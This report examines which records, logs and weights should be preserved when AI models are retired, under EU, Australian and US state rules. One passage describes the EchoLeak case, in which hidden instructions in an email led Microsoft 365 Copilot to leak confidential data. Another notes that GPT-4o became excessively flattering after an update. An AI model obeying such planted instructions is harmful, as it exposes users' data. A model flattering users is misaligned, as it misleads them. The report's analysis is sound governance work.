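# What Records Should Be Kept When an AI Model Is Retired

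## What a retired AI model leaves behind

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and software uses them to turn an input into an answer. A company that offers a model to the public typically runs it for a year or two and then retires it, which means withdrawing it from service. Some organisations call this deprecation or decommissioning. Besides the weights, a retired model leaves behind test reports, request logs, measurements and approvals. Privacy law, customer contracts and company policy give the developer reasons to delete much of this material. Investigators, courts and regulators may need it months or years later, so someone has to decide which records to keep, how long to keep them, and who may stop a deletion.

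### Retirement, retraining and replacement

When a model is retired, customers' requests to it fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page distinguishes this from deprecation, when a model still runs but has an end date. OpenAI calls retirement "shutdown". It gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless it has safety or compliance reasons to move faster, but a preview model can be shut down with about two weeks' notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice.

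A retired model's files may well outlast the service. Anthropic has committed to preserving weights for the long term, and OpenAI may sell a developer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Cloud companies also set their own shutdown dates. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026), a preprint about auditing AI decisions after the model has gone, points out that Claude Sonnet 3.7 left Anthropic's own platforms on 19 February 2026 but had a later shutdown date on Google Cloud. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that a developer cannot really retire a model once it has published the weights, because other people hold copies and can build on them.

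Models do not last long in service. In Siddiqui's count of 22 retirements at three providers, which Ku and Siddiqui rechecked, the median time from release to retirement was 16.4 months, with a range of 3.9 to 40.3. The sample is small, but GPT-5 is close to the median. OpenAI has scheduled the version dated 7 August 2025 for retirement on 11 December 2026, about 16 months later.

Retraining is different because it produces new weights, so the developer must choose between the old model and the new one. *Phorecaster365* (2026) describes a design for a drug-sales forecasting system in which retraining creates only a candidate. Reviewers compare the candidate with the current model, and the system records who approved the switch and on what conditions. The team also keeps the old model with its data definitions and calibration settings, because the model file alone cannot reproduce the earlier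 service.

A provider can also put a different model behind the same product name, so a later investigator whose log contains only that name may be unable to tell which model gave an answer. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. The name "gpt-5.6" is an alias, and the provider can point it at another model later. Dated names are safer, but they don't remove the problem entirely. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) discusses services whose configuration changes while the dated label stays the same.

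An investigator also can't learn how a retired model behaved by questioning its replacement. Ku and Siddiqui compared how Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B answered 50 cases that each model had to approve or decline. Groq, which hosts both models, recommends GPT-OSS 120B as a substitute for Llama 3.3 70B. Their usual decisions differed in 19 cases, and in 18 of those Llama approved and GPT-OSS declined. The comparison was not planned in advance, and the runs used different length and reasoning settings, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, the result is enough to rule out treating the new model's behaviour as evidence of the old one's.

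### The records and who holds them

The trail falls into five classes, two of which need defining first: logs and transcripts, and performance data. An event log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system did, such as requests, outputs and calls to outside tools. A transcript is the full record of one session, including any reasoning the system wrote down. Performance data measure how the system ran. They include latency histories, which track response times, and confidence scores, which indicate how likely a model's or classifier's outputs are to be right or to belong to a category.

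| Record class | What an investigator can learn from it | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and configuration (version, settings, standing instructions) | How the model responds to a new test, if someone can still run it | Developer; sometimes a cloud host |
| Technical documents and test results | What the developer knew, and what changed between versions | Developer |
| Event logs and transcripts | What happened in a particular case | Developer, cloud host or customer, depending on whose software made the record |
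| Performance data | When the system began to run differently | Whoever operated the service |
| Administrative records (approvals, access logs, incident tickets) | Who decided, who had access and who received a warning | Each organisation, for its own staff |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains in more detail which records can reveal which causes of an incident involving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. It separates faults in how developers built the system, circumstances such as a malicious web page, and errors in how the agent handled the task. A user's prompts are relevant only to the circumstances, and a log of changes between versions is relevant only to how the system was built. The agent's written reasoning is relevant to all three, although according to the paper it does not always match the process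 that produced the answer.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data. They could tell from public information that the software around the model had not filtered out the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for the user's own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These two faults need different repairs. Investigators would need the activity logs and reasoning traces to tell which one occurred, and the change log to judge Microsoft's patch.

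Companies can choose how much to log. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist on which a company must state whether it logs full content or only metadata, such as the time and the model version. The checklist also covers calls to outside models. An investigator with only metadata could establish that a hiring tool answered at 14:02, but not what it answered.

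Three parties often control these records. A customer may hold the conversations, a cloud host the request logs, and the developer the weights and test results. According to a lawyers' guide on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, vendors often do not retain key information by default, or hold it in forms the customer cannot easily control. The guide recommends deciding in advance who can suspend deletion, and securing contractual rights to export and preserve records after the contract ends.

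### How deletion works

Most deletion follows a retention schedule, which sets how long an organisation keeps each kind of record before deleting it. A legal hold suspends that schedule when records may be needed for a dispute or investigation, but it can save only records that still exist when it begins. Many schedules in Europe are based on storage limitation, the data-protection principle that an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) accordingly counts a deletion policy as part of good record-keeping.

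Some customers want no waiting period before their data is deleted. Under a contract term called zero data retention, the provider does not store the customer's prompts and outputs after answering. The provider then has none to preserve if a hold is imposed later, and any copy the customer kept is the only one. De-identification is a milder measure in which the organisation removes or replaces the details that link a record to a person. It works well on account numbers but much less well on a long conversation in which someone describes their illness and their employer.

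### Reasons to delete and reasons to keep

Privacy is a serious reason to delete logs, because they contain whatever people typed. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) describes organisations that store every kind of log in case they need to prove compliance with the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. In 2022, however, Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for storing excessive information in its logs about people's erasure requests. The paper recommends keeping erased data out of logs, recording only what is essential and giving old logs an expiry date.

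Deleting records also improves security, since nobody can steal a record that no longer exists. Storage costs money, particularly for agents that read many pages in one session, and a developer may have promised in its contracts to delete customers' records. Companies may also worry about litigation, since AI transcripts can preserve "unusually organized evidence of strategy and intent", according to the guide on Mondaq. A company's wish to delete such evidence deserves less sympathy than a patient's wish for privacy, but the guide is right that not every prompt is a record anyone must keep.

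Even a developer with full access to a model can find it hard to identify the cause of a fault. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together caused the fault. Nobody could form that hypothesis without a record of the separate changes. The central point of *AI Debris* (2026) is that a retired model's outputs remain in other people's files and decisions. Correcting those outputs also requires records, because someone must know which version produced which output.

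A subtler argument for keeping records is accountability. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026), a proposal for auditing data sharing between organisations, argues that without kept evidence, no auditor can check whether a given exchange of data respected data minimisation, the rule that organisations should collect only what they need. This is its reply to the objection that keeping more data violates that rule. The argument is persuasive, but it justifies keeping only the evidence needed for the check, which may be much less than every conversation.

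When a provider withdraws a model, researchers can no longer repeat studies that used it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review that found more than 4,600 studies of language models in clinical medicine, in which about two thirds of the evaluated models were OpenAI's. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models named in one study were no longer available by 17 August 2026, about two months after the measurements ended. The raw outputs survive, so a reader can recheck the analysis, but nobody can put new questions to the missing models.

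The reasons for keeping records and the reasons for deleting them conflict more for some records than for others. Approvals, test results and change logs contain little about customers, so the privacy argument against keeping them is weak. That argument is stronger for weights, because models can memorise personal details from their training data. The conflict is greatest for transcripts and detailed logs, which are the most intrusive records and the ones investigators most often need.

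### An invented timeline

In this invented example, a developer launches a model on day 0, changes its standing instructions on day 250, and retires it on day 400. On day 490, a customer suspects that the model had been giving dangerous advice. The developer deletes each record once it passes an age limit. Three realistic limits are 30 days, six months and ten years. Thirty days is a common company default for conversations. For high-risk systems, EU law requires logs to be kept for at least six months and technical documents for ten years.

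| Rule | What survives on day 490 | What a hold on day 400 would have saved |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, for logs and transcripts | Nothing; the last records went by day 431 | Days 370 to 400 |
| Six months (183 days), for logs | Days 307 to 400 | Days 217 to 400 |
| Ten years from launch, for technical documents | All of them, until about day 3,650 | All of them |

Under the 30-day rule, the investigators have documents but no conversations. Under the six-month rule, they have logs from roughly the last three months of service. These logs all date from after the change on day 250, so the investigators cannot compare the model's behaviour before and after it. The technical documents may show that the instructions changed, but not how this affected users. If someone had suspended deletion on the day of retirement, the six-month logs would have reached back to day 217 and included conversations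 from before the change. Without a hold, each day of delay loses another day of logs, and the last log will be gone by day 584.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on security incidents involving agents, raises the same worry that six months may pass before anyone recognises an attack that builds up in small steps. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation is needed. That would fail in the invented case, because nobody suspected anything until the initial period was over. They also suggest that developers store logs for longer from the outset when an agent does riskier work, such as helping people with financial decisions, which would work better here.

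None of the three rules covers the weights. If the developer kept the weights and the old configuration, investigators could run new tests on day 490, though they might have to guess which inputs caused the trouble.

### The Australian decommissioning standard

The last chapter of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) sets out a procedure for government agencies to shut down an entire AI system, including its servers and storage, which is a larger job than retiring one model. An agency first writes a plan that identifies each component to shut down or reuse, and why. It analyses the effects on its operations and legal duties, and tells staff, partners and users what will happen and when.

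At shutdown, the agency must preserve "any records related to an AI system", including those from the retirement, so it can respond to future audits and inquiries. It then disables the system's computing resources, wipes servers and storage devices, and closes cloud services, "ensuring no data remains". Finally, it compiles its decisions and the lessons learnt, and delivers a report. An agency must do all of this to meet the standard, but when the standard launched in July 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) only encouraged agencies to begin applying it.

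An agency can preserve records and still leave no data behind only if someone copies the records elsewhere before the wipe. The chapter does not state this order. The missing step is in the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, which the decommissioning plan must follow. It advises agencies to move the records they need to keep into an approved system, because AI systems generally make poor record-keeping systems. A later addendum for AI agents increases the risk of losing records. In it, the Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to ensure that each agent's logs are "properly removed or repurposed". The duty to preserve records still applies, but an engineer working from the addendum alone could easily miss it.

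The two bodies also differ on how much to keep. "Any records" is broad, whereas the National Archives of Australia lets agencies destroy low-value drafts and most prompts once they have no further business use. It expects fuller records, including prompts, design documents and tests, where an agency relies on the system for decisions. This is a sensible way to limit storage, but staff judge a record's value before anyone knows about a fault, so they may destroy a routine prompt that would have been evidence of it.

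The decommissioning chapter sets no retention period of its own, names nobody with the power to halt a wipe, and does not mention weights. An agency that had run the invented model and followed the chapter would have its plan, impact analysis and final report on day 490. It would still have the conversations only if someone had chosen to copy them before day 400.

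## Europe: ten years for documents, six months for logs

The Australian standard leaves retention periods to other rules. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets them, but only for high-risk AI systems. These fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces). The second covers some AI in products regulated by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

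The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. A software company that sells a CV-screening tool is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. The Act's high-risk rules apply to the whole system rather than the model inside it, so a provider can retire a model and keep selling the same tool with another.

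### When the duties begin

Nobody has to keep these records yet. The first duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market once the provider has supplied the first unit of that type and model, so the provider can keep selling identical copies without taking on the new duties. A CV-screening tool launched in 2026 and retired unchanged in 2029 would never come under the log rules. Replacing the language model inside the tool would probably count as a significant change, and models stay in service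 so briefly that few tools built on someone else's model will remain unchanged for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change.

### What a system must be able to record

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these records should help people notice when the system presents a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

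Article 12 lists required fields only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and which people verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider chooses the fields. The article does not mention prompts, outputs, response times or confidence scores.

The EU AI Act requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. For a CV-screening tool, that should rule out a log containing only metadata, which would not show whether the tool had marked down women. But "appropriate" is open to interpretation, and a provider that wanted to log less could argue that metadata is enough.

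### Documents: ten years from launch

Article 18 requires the provider to keep certain documents for ten years. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists the technical documentation, the provider's quality management system records, and the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider declares that the system meets the Act. If a notified body (an outside organisation that certifies products before sale) took part, the provider must also keep that body's decisions and the changes it approved.

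The technical documentation is likely to be the most useful record for an investigator. It covers the system's intended purpose, design, data sources, testing methods and risk management, according to *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*. A regulator reading it years later could learn what the provider tested before launch, and perhaps what it chose not to test.

The provider must keep all this "at the disposal of the national competent authorities". Article 18 gives a job applicant rejected by the tool no right to read the documents. A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality regulator, can request them from the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. Under the 2026 amendments, that authority must provide the documents, requesting them from the provider or deployer if necessary. Each member state must also decide how the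 documents stay available if the provider goes bankrupt within the ten years.

The ten years run from the day the provider puts the system on the market or into service, regardless of when it is retired. If a tool is retired after 16 months, the provider must keep its documents for more than eight and a half years afterward. The period for a hospital device that stays in use for twelve years ends while the device is still running.

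The start of the ten years is less clear when a provider sells copies over several years. The European Union settled on the date of the first copy when deciding which older systems are exempt. Article 18 has no such rule, so a cautious provider would count from the last copy it sold.

No article requires the provider to keep the weights or keep the model runnable, so a regulator in year eight may have a complete file on a system that nobody can test. If the file shows that the provider checked the tool for bias against women but not against older applicants, the regulator can't run the missing check. The provider's current model is a poor substitute, given how differently Ku and Siddiqui's two models decided the same cases.

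### Logs: six months

Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* attributes log-keeping to Article 18, which could mislead a reader into thinking that logs must be kept for ten years.

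Who must keep the logs depends on who controls them. If the CV-screening tool runs on the provider's servers, the employer may hold no logs, and an investigator can rely only on the provider's duty to keep them. If the employer runs the software on its own machines, the provider may hold none, and the investigator can rely only on the employer's duty. Logs that only a cloud host controls could fall outside both duties, which is another reason for the contract to specify who controls the logs.

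Six months is a minimum. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, treats it as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. If applicants can challenge a hiring decision for a year, six months is arguably too short for the hiring tool's purpose, and the deployer should keep the logs longer. A company worried about privacy claims will still be tempted to choose the shortest period it can defend.

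The rules differ in some sectors. Financial institutions keep their logs as part of the records that financial-services law already requires. For AI in machinery, the EU has moved most of the rules into its machinery law, and the Commission must add the Article 19 duty to keep logs to that law by August 2028.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that most mid-market companies have retention policies, but often cannot prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

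### A complaint in 2032

Suppose a provider puts a CV-screening tool on the market on 10 January 2028 and retires it on 10 January 2031. On 10 March 2032, a woman complains that the tool rejected her in October 2030 because of a gap in her employment when she had a child. Recruitment is an Annex III use, so the duties applied from the day of launch. The provider and the company using the tool kept all their records only for the legal minimum, which here is six months for logs.

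| Record | Minimum period | Position on 10 March 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, quality records, declaration of conformity | Until 10 January 2038 | Provider must still have them |
| Notified body's decisions, if one took part | Until 10 January 2038 | Provider must still have them |
| Provider's logs | Six months from each entry | The last entry could go by 10 July 2031 |
| Employer's logs | Six months from each entry | The last entry could go by 10 July 2031 |
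| Weights and a working copy | None | Available only if the provider chose to keep them |

The log entry for her application, which matters most, could have been deleted in April 2031. The regulator can still read how the provider tested the tool and what it knew about employment gaps. But the regulator can't see what the tool did with her CV, and it can't submit a similar CV to find out unless the provider kept a working copy of the tool. The documents kept under the ten-year rule may help prove a design fault that affected everyone, but they are much less useful for proving what happened to one applicant.

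The gap is odder given the time limits for enforcement. The EU's AI Office supervises high-risk systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with some exceptions. It has five years to act on a continuing infringement, counted from the day the infringement ends. If our tool came under the AI Office and broke the rules until its retirement, the office could open a case as late as January 2036, four and a half years after the last log could lawfully be deleted.

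The launch date also matters. If this were a medical device under Annex I, its January 2028 launch would come before the new duties applied. The provider would be exempt from them, including Articles 18 and 19, unless it significantly changed the design after August 2028. Product-safety law might still require it to keep some documents.

### How the GDPR limits log-keeping

Logs from a CV-screening tool contain names, work histories and sometimes details of illness or pregnancy, so the GDPR applies to them from the moment the system writes them. Under Article 6 of the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis for holding personal data, and one such basis is a legal obligation to hold it. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act provide that basis for the logs they cover. A company that also records every keystroke in case the data proves useful needs another basis, usually a legitimate interest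 that it has weighed against the interests of the people concerned.

Article 5 of the GDPR limits what a log may contain (data minimisation) and how long it may be kept (storage limitation), but it sets no fixed period. A company that wants to keep logs for two years could cite the AI Act's "period appropriate to the intended purpose", but it should be able to explain why the system's purpose requires two years.

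Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, for example when the organisation no longer needs it for its original purpose. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* reproduces the article with its exemptions. Under two of these, an organisation may refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim.

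In rough terms, if the applicant asks the employer to erase a log entry in month two, the employer can refuse because the six months are still running. If she asks in month eight, the employer has to erase it unless it has a good reason to keep it longer, or a legal claim or another exemption applies. An actual dispute should be enough to meet the legal claim exemption, but a general feeling that somebody might sue one day probably isn't.

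The employer also has to explain a refusal. The same paper mentions Bet365, a betting company in Denmark that refused to erase betting data that the law required it to keep for five years. The company was right to refuse, but the regulator penalised or warned it for not giving the reason.

Under both Article 19 and Article 26(6) of the AI Act, the six-month minimum applies unless EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". On one reading, the GDPR can shorten the six months whenever a log is more intrusive than useful. On another, only a more precise rule can do so, because the GDPR's general principles set no specific period. The second reading is more workable, since otherwise every company could set its own minimum. But the wording refers directly to data-protection law, so a company that deleted sensitive logs early would have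 an argument for the first reading.

The AI Act itself contains at least one precise rule of this kind. Police who use face recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect need authorisation from a judge or similar authority, which they can sometimes get after the search has begun. If the authority refuses, Article 26(10) requires them to stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. Presumably this includes personal data in the logs, however recent. The police must still document each use in the case file, so a reviewer can establish that a search took place even after the data is deleted. Keeping a separate record of use in this way is a sensible model for other intrusive logs.

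The Belgian reprimand over excessive logging is consistent with this, but it did not concern an AI system's event log, and a reprimand is a mild sanction. Belgian practice also did not rule out all logs of erasure requests. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* also lists an unnamed Belgian company whose log of requests was exempt from erasure, but which got into trouble for not telling the person who had asked. The lesson for AI logs is that a duty to keep a log does not justify recording everything in it.

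Regulators have little experience with the AI Act's log rules, but they have often seen companies mishandle overlapping laws. Of the 205 erasure decisions from the GDPR's first five years that the paper analysed, 37 involved a failure to account properly for another law. The researchers found no case in which a regulator penalised an organisation for erasing too much, and they suggest that organisations should usually grant doubtful erasure requests. That advice was reasonable when organisations were penalised only for erasing too little, but applying it to a log that Article 19 requires could now lead a company to destroy evidence unlawfully.

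Truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, so companies may hope to avoid the conflict by anonymising logs after six months and keeping them indefinitely. Regulators have rejected weak versions of this. In 2019, the Danish regulator fined a taxi company that had anonymised 9 million ride records but kept enough other information to reconstruct them. A year later, Greek regulators reprimanded the insurer Axa for anonymising customer data to keep it past its expiry date. Anonymising is itself a use of personal data, so it also needs a legal basis.

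### After a serious incident

Article 73 comes closest to a legal hold. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of the provider or deployer learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action.

During that investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The article does not require the provider to wait for their permission. The restriction applies to investigations that involve altering the system, and it does not expressly require anyone to suspend a log schedule, preserve the weights or postpone a planned retirement.

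A provider that deleted the only copy of a model during an investigation would find it hard to defend doing so, because the deletion would clearly affect any later evaluation. Routine deletion is the bigger risk, since a schedule that removes one day of logs every night destroys evidence without anyone altering the system. Deployers face a similar problem under Article 26(5), which requires them to suspend use if they have reason to think a system presents a risk. Suspension preserves the system's current state, but existing logs may still be deleted on schedule.

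Authorities can also force a retirement. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that regulators may order a recall or withdrawal from the market within seven days of receiving a report. An authority that does this would be wise to also order the provider to preserve logs and weights, since withdrawal is an obvious time for the provider to delete them.

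The EU did not postpone Article 73, but it will probably have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems were postponed and older systems are largely exempt.

### General-purpose models and internal use

The rules above concern high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate duties, and many follow the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply. Companies that sign its transparency chapter promise to keep earlier versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. Under the safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories keep records of serious incidents for at least five years from the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later. Unlike the Article 18 period, this one is not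 tied to the launch.

The code is voluntary, and in the 2026 amendments lawmakers described such codes as having "limited legal effect". A developer can still rely on a code that the EU has assessed as adequate. As with Article 18, the ten-year promise covers descriptions of a model but does not ensure that anyone can still run it.

Whether these rules apply to a model that a company uses only internally depends on the wording of Article 2. As set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the article covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but it covers providers of general-purpose models only if they place them on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a bank that builds a CV-screening tool for its own recruitment is covered. A laboratory that trains a general-purpose model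 and uses it only for research generally isn't.

Some internal uses may count as putting a model on the market, because a recital to the Act treats a model as on the market if its developer builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. Still, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's incident-reporting duty for the most capable models begins when a model goes on the market, and that OpenAI says the main model in that breach never did. A developer could train a model that never goes on the market, use it for a year and then delete all its records without breaching the record-keeping rules described here.

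### Unfinished standards and guidance

The Act leaves the details of logging to technical standards. The main international one is ISO/IEC 24970, which covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* from StandICT.eu, a European standards project. It reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, and StandICT.eu still listed it as a final draft in September, though catalogue entries may be out of date. DIN, the German standards body, already gives it a 2026 number in its *Artificial intelligence* entry. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* entry gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

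A second standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is meant to connect this work to the Act. The European standards bodies sent a draft to their members for comment in May. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical content and the European one maps it to the Act's requirements. Once the EU has accepted the European standard, a provider that follows it can be presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers.

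The draft may help with performance data, which Article 12 does not mention. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it separates changes inside the system, such as in sensor values, data or performance, from changes outside it, such as new users or a new environment. It also covers how to choose which events to log. That could lead providers to routinely record slowing responses or falling confidence scores. VDE's list of topics does not include how long to keep these records.

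Guidance from the Commission is also running late. The Act required guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 26 September, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The 2026 amendments give the Commission until 1 August 2027 to explain how product manufacturers can combine the Act with their existing safety rules, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale. The European Union also told the Commission to prepare guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. These include the logging requirement and the six-month rule for deployers, but not Articles 18 and 19, which set the provider's retention periods.

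## American state laws on keeping AI records

The EU requires technical documents to be kept for ten years after a system goes on the market. American states start the retention period at other points, and New York and Colorado have each changed their original starting point. The starting point can matter as much as the length of the period, because it affects whether a record still exists when someone asks about a retired model.

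The states had no federal rule to follow. In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, recommended that federal agencies require independent audits and inspections of high-risk AI systems, but the recommendation was not binding. At least four states have since passed laws that require record-keeping, and Illinois is the first to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models.

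New York, California and Illinois regulate frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their laws place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Colorado's law covers software that influences decisions about people's jobs, homes, loans and similar matters.

| Law | Records | Start of the clock | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
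| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Information redacted from published safety documents | Not stated | Five years |
| California, SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Information redacted from published safety documents | Not stated | Five years |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 1 January 2028) | Full audit report | End of deployment | Five years |
| Colorado, SB 26-189, for developers (from 1 January 2027) | Version identifiers, changelogs, update notices | Creation of the record | Three years |
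| Colorado, SB 26-189, for deployers (from 1 January 2027) | Records that show compliance | Date of the decision | Three years |

### New York's discarded clock

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required a developer to keep its full safety protocol for as long as the model was publicly available, plus five years. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

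New York's legislature passed a similar rule in 2025, in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a developer would have had to record the tests used in any assessment of a frontier model in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. The developer would have had to keep those records while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. An early draft from the New York State Senate set the same retention period for the safety protocol and an annual audit report.

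The final law dropped this rule. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the whole article, and the governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. In the final text, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The developer may redact the report to protect, for example, trade secrets or security, but must then keep the unredacted information for five years.

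The final text imposes a much smaller duty than the 2025 text. Suppose a developer runs forty tests, publishes a two-page summary and redacts one paragraph. The 2025 text would have required it to keep the details of all forty tests, but the final text only requires it to keep the redacted paragraph. If the developer writes a summary vague enough to need no redactions, it doesn't have to keep anything.

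The final text also does not specify when the five years begin. Publication is the most natural starting point, and since the report must be published by the day of deployment, the rule would then work much like one that counts from launch. The state office that supervises the act can make rules to implement it, so it could settle the question.

The retention duty is also weakly enforced. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. Destroying the unredacted information is not on that list, though a large developer that promises in its framework to keep test records still risks a penalty if it breaks that promise. The early draft allowed penalties for any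 breach of the section containing the retention duties, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Some evidence will survive outside the company because the new office's copies do not depend on the developer's retention schedule. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. But an incident report needs to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The office could therefore have a report of an incident but no way to get the logs that explained it, because they were already gone.

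### California's two sets of rules

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it protects whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical, and SB 53 has the same five-year rule for redacted information as the RAISE Act.

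California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk, according to JD Supra, a legal publishing site. New York's limit is 72 hours. Investigators could lose evidence during California's longer reporting period. If a developer deletes each log after 30 days and nobody suspends the schedule, half of the logs it held on the day of discovery will be gone by day 15, compared with about a tenth after 72 hours.

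California's civil-rights regulations on hiring have a different purpose and cover employers' data about individual applicants. Since October 2025 they have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems, and the retention period usually cited is four years. Employers should check the current regulations for when the period begins and exactly which data it covers. Four years would be eight times the EU's minimum for logs, and long enough for most applicants to find out that they have grounds for a complaint.

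### Colorado's two clocks

Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, required organisations using high-risk systems to keep their impact assessments for three years after a system's final deployment. The replacement law drops that retention period. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

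Colorado's new AI law keeps the three-year retention period but changes when it starts. It also changes which records must be kept, because it no longer requires impact assessments (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) says the new law maintains the three-year retention duties, which is accurate only for their length.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a developer to keep records showing that it gave its customers the mandated documentation, and to keep each record for at least three years after creating it. These records expressly include version identifiers, changelogs and notices of material updates, and a change to the model's parameters can count as a material update. They are useful to an investigator, who may have no other way to learn when a provider switched the model behind a product name.

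Deployers must keep their records for at least three years after each decision. In the European example, the log entry for the woman rejected by a CV-screening tool in October 2030 could have been deleted six months later, but a Colorado employer would have to keep its records of the decision until October 2033.

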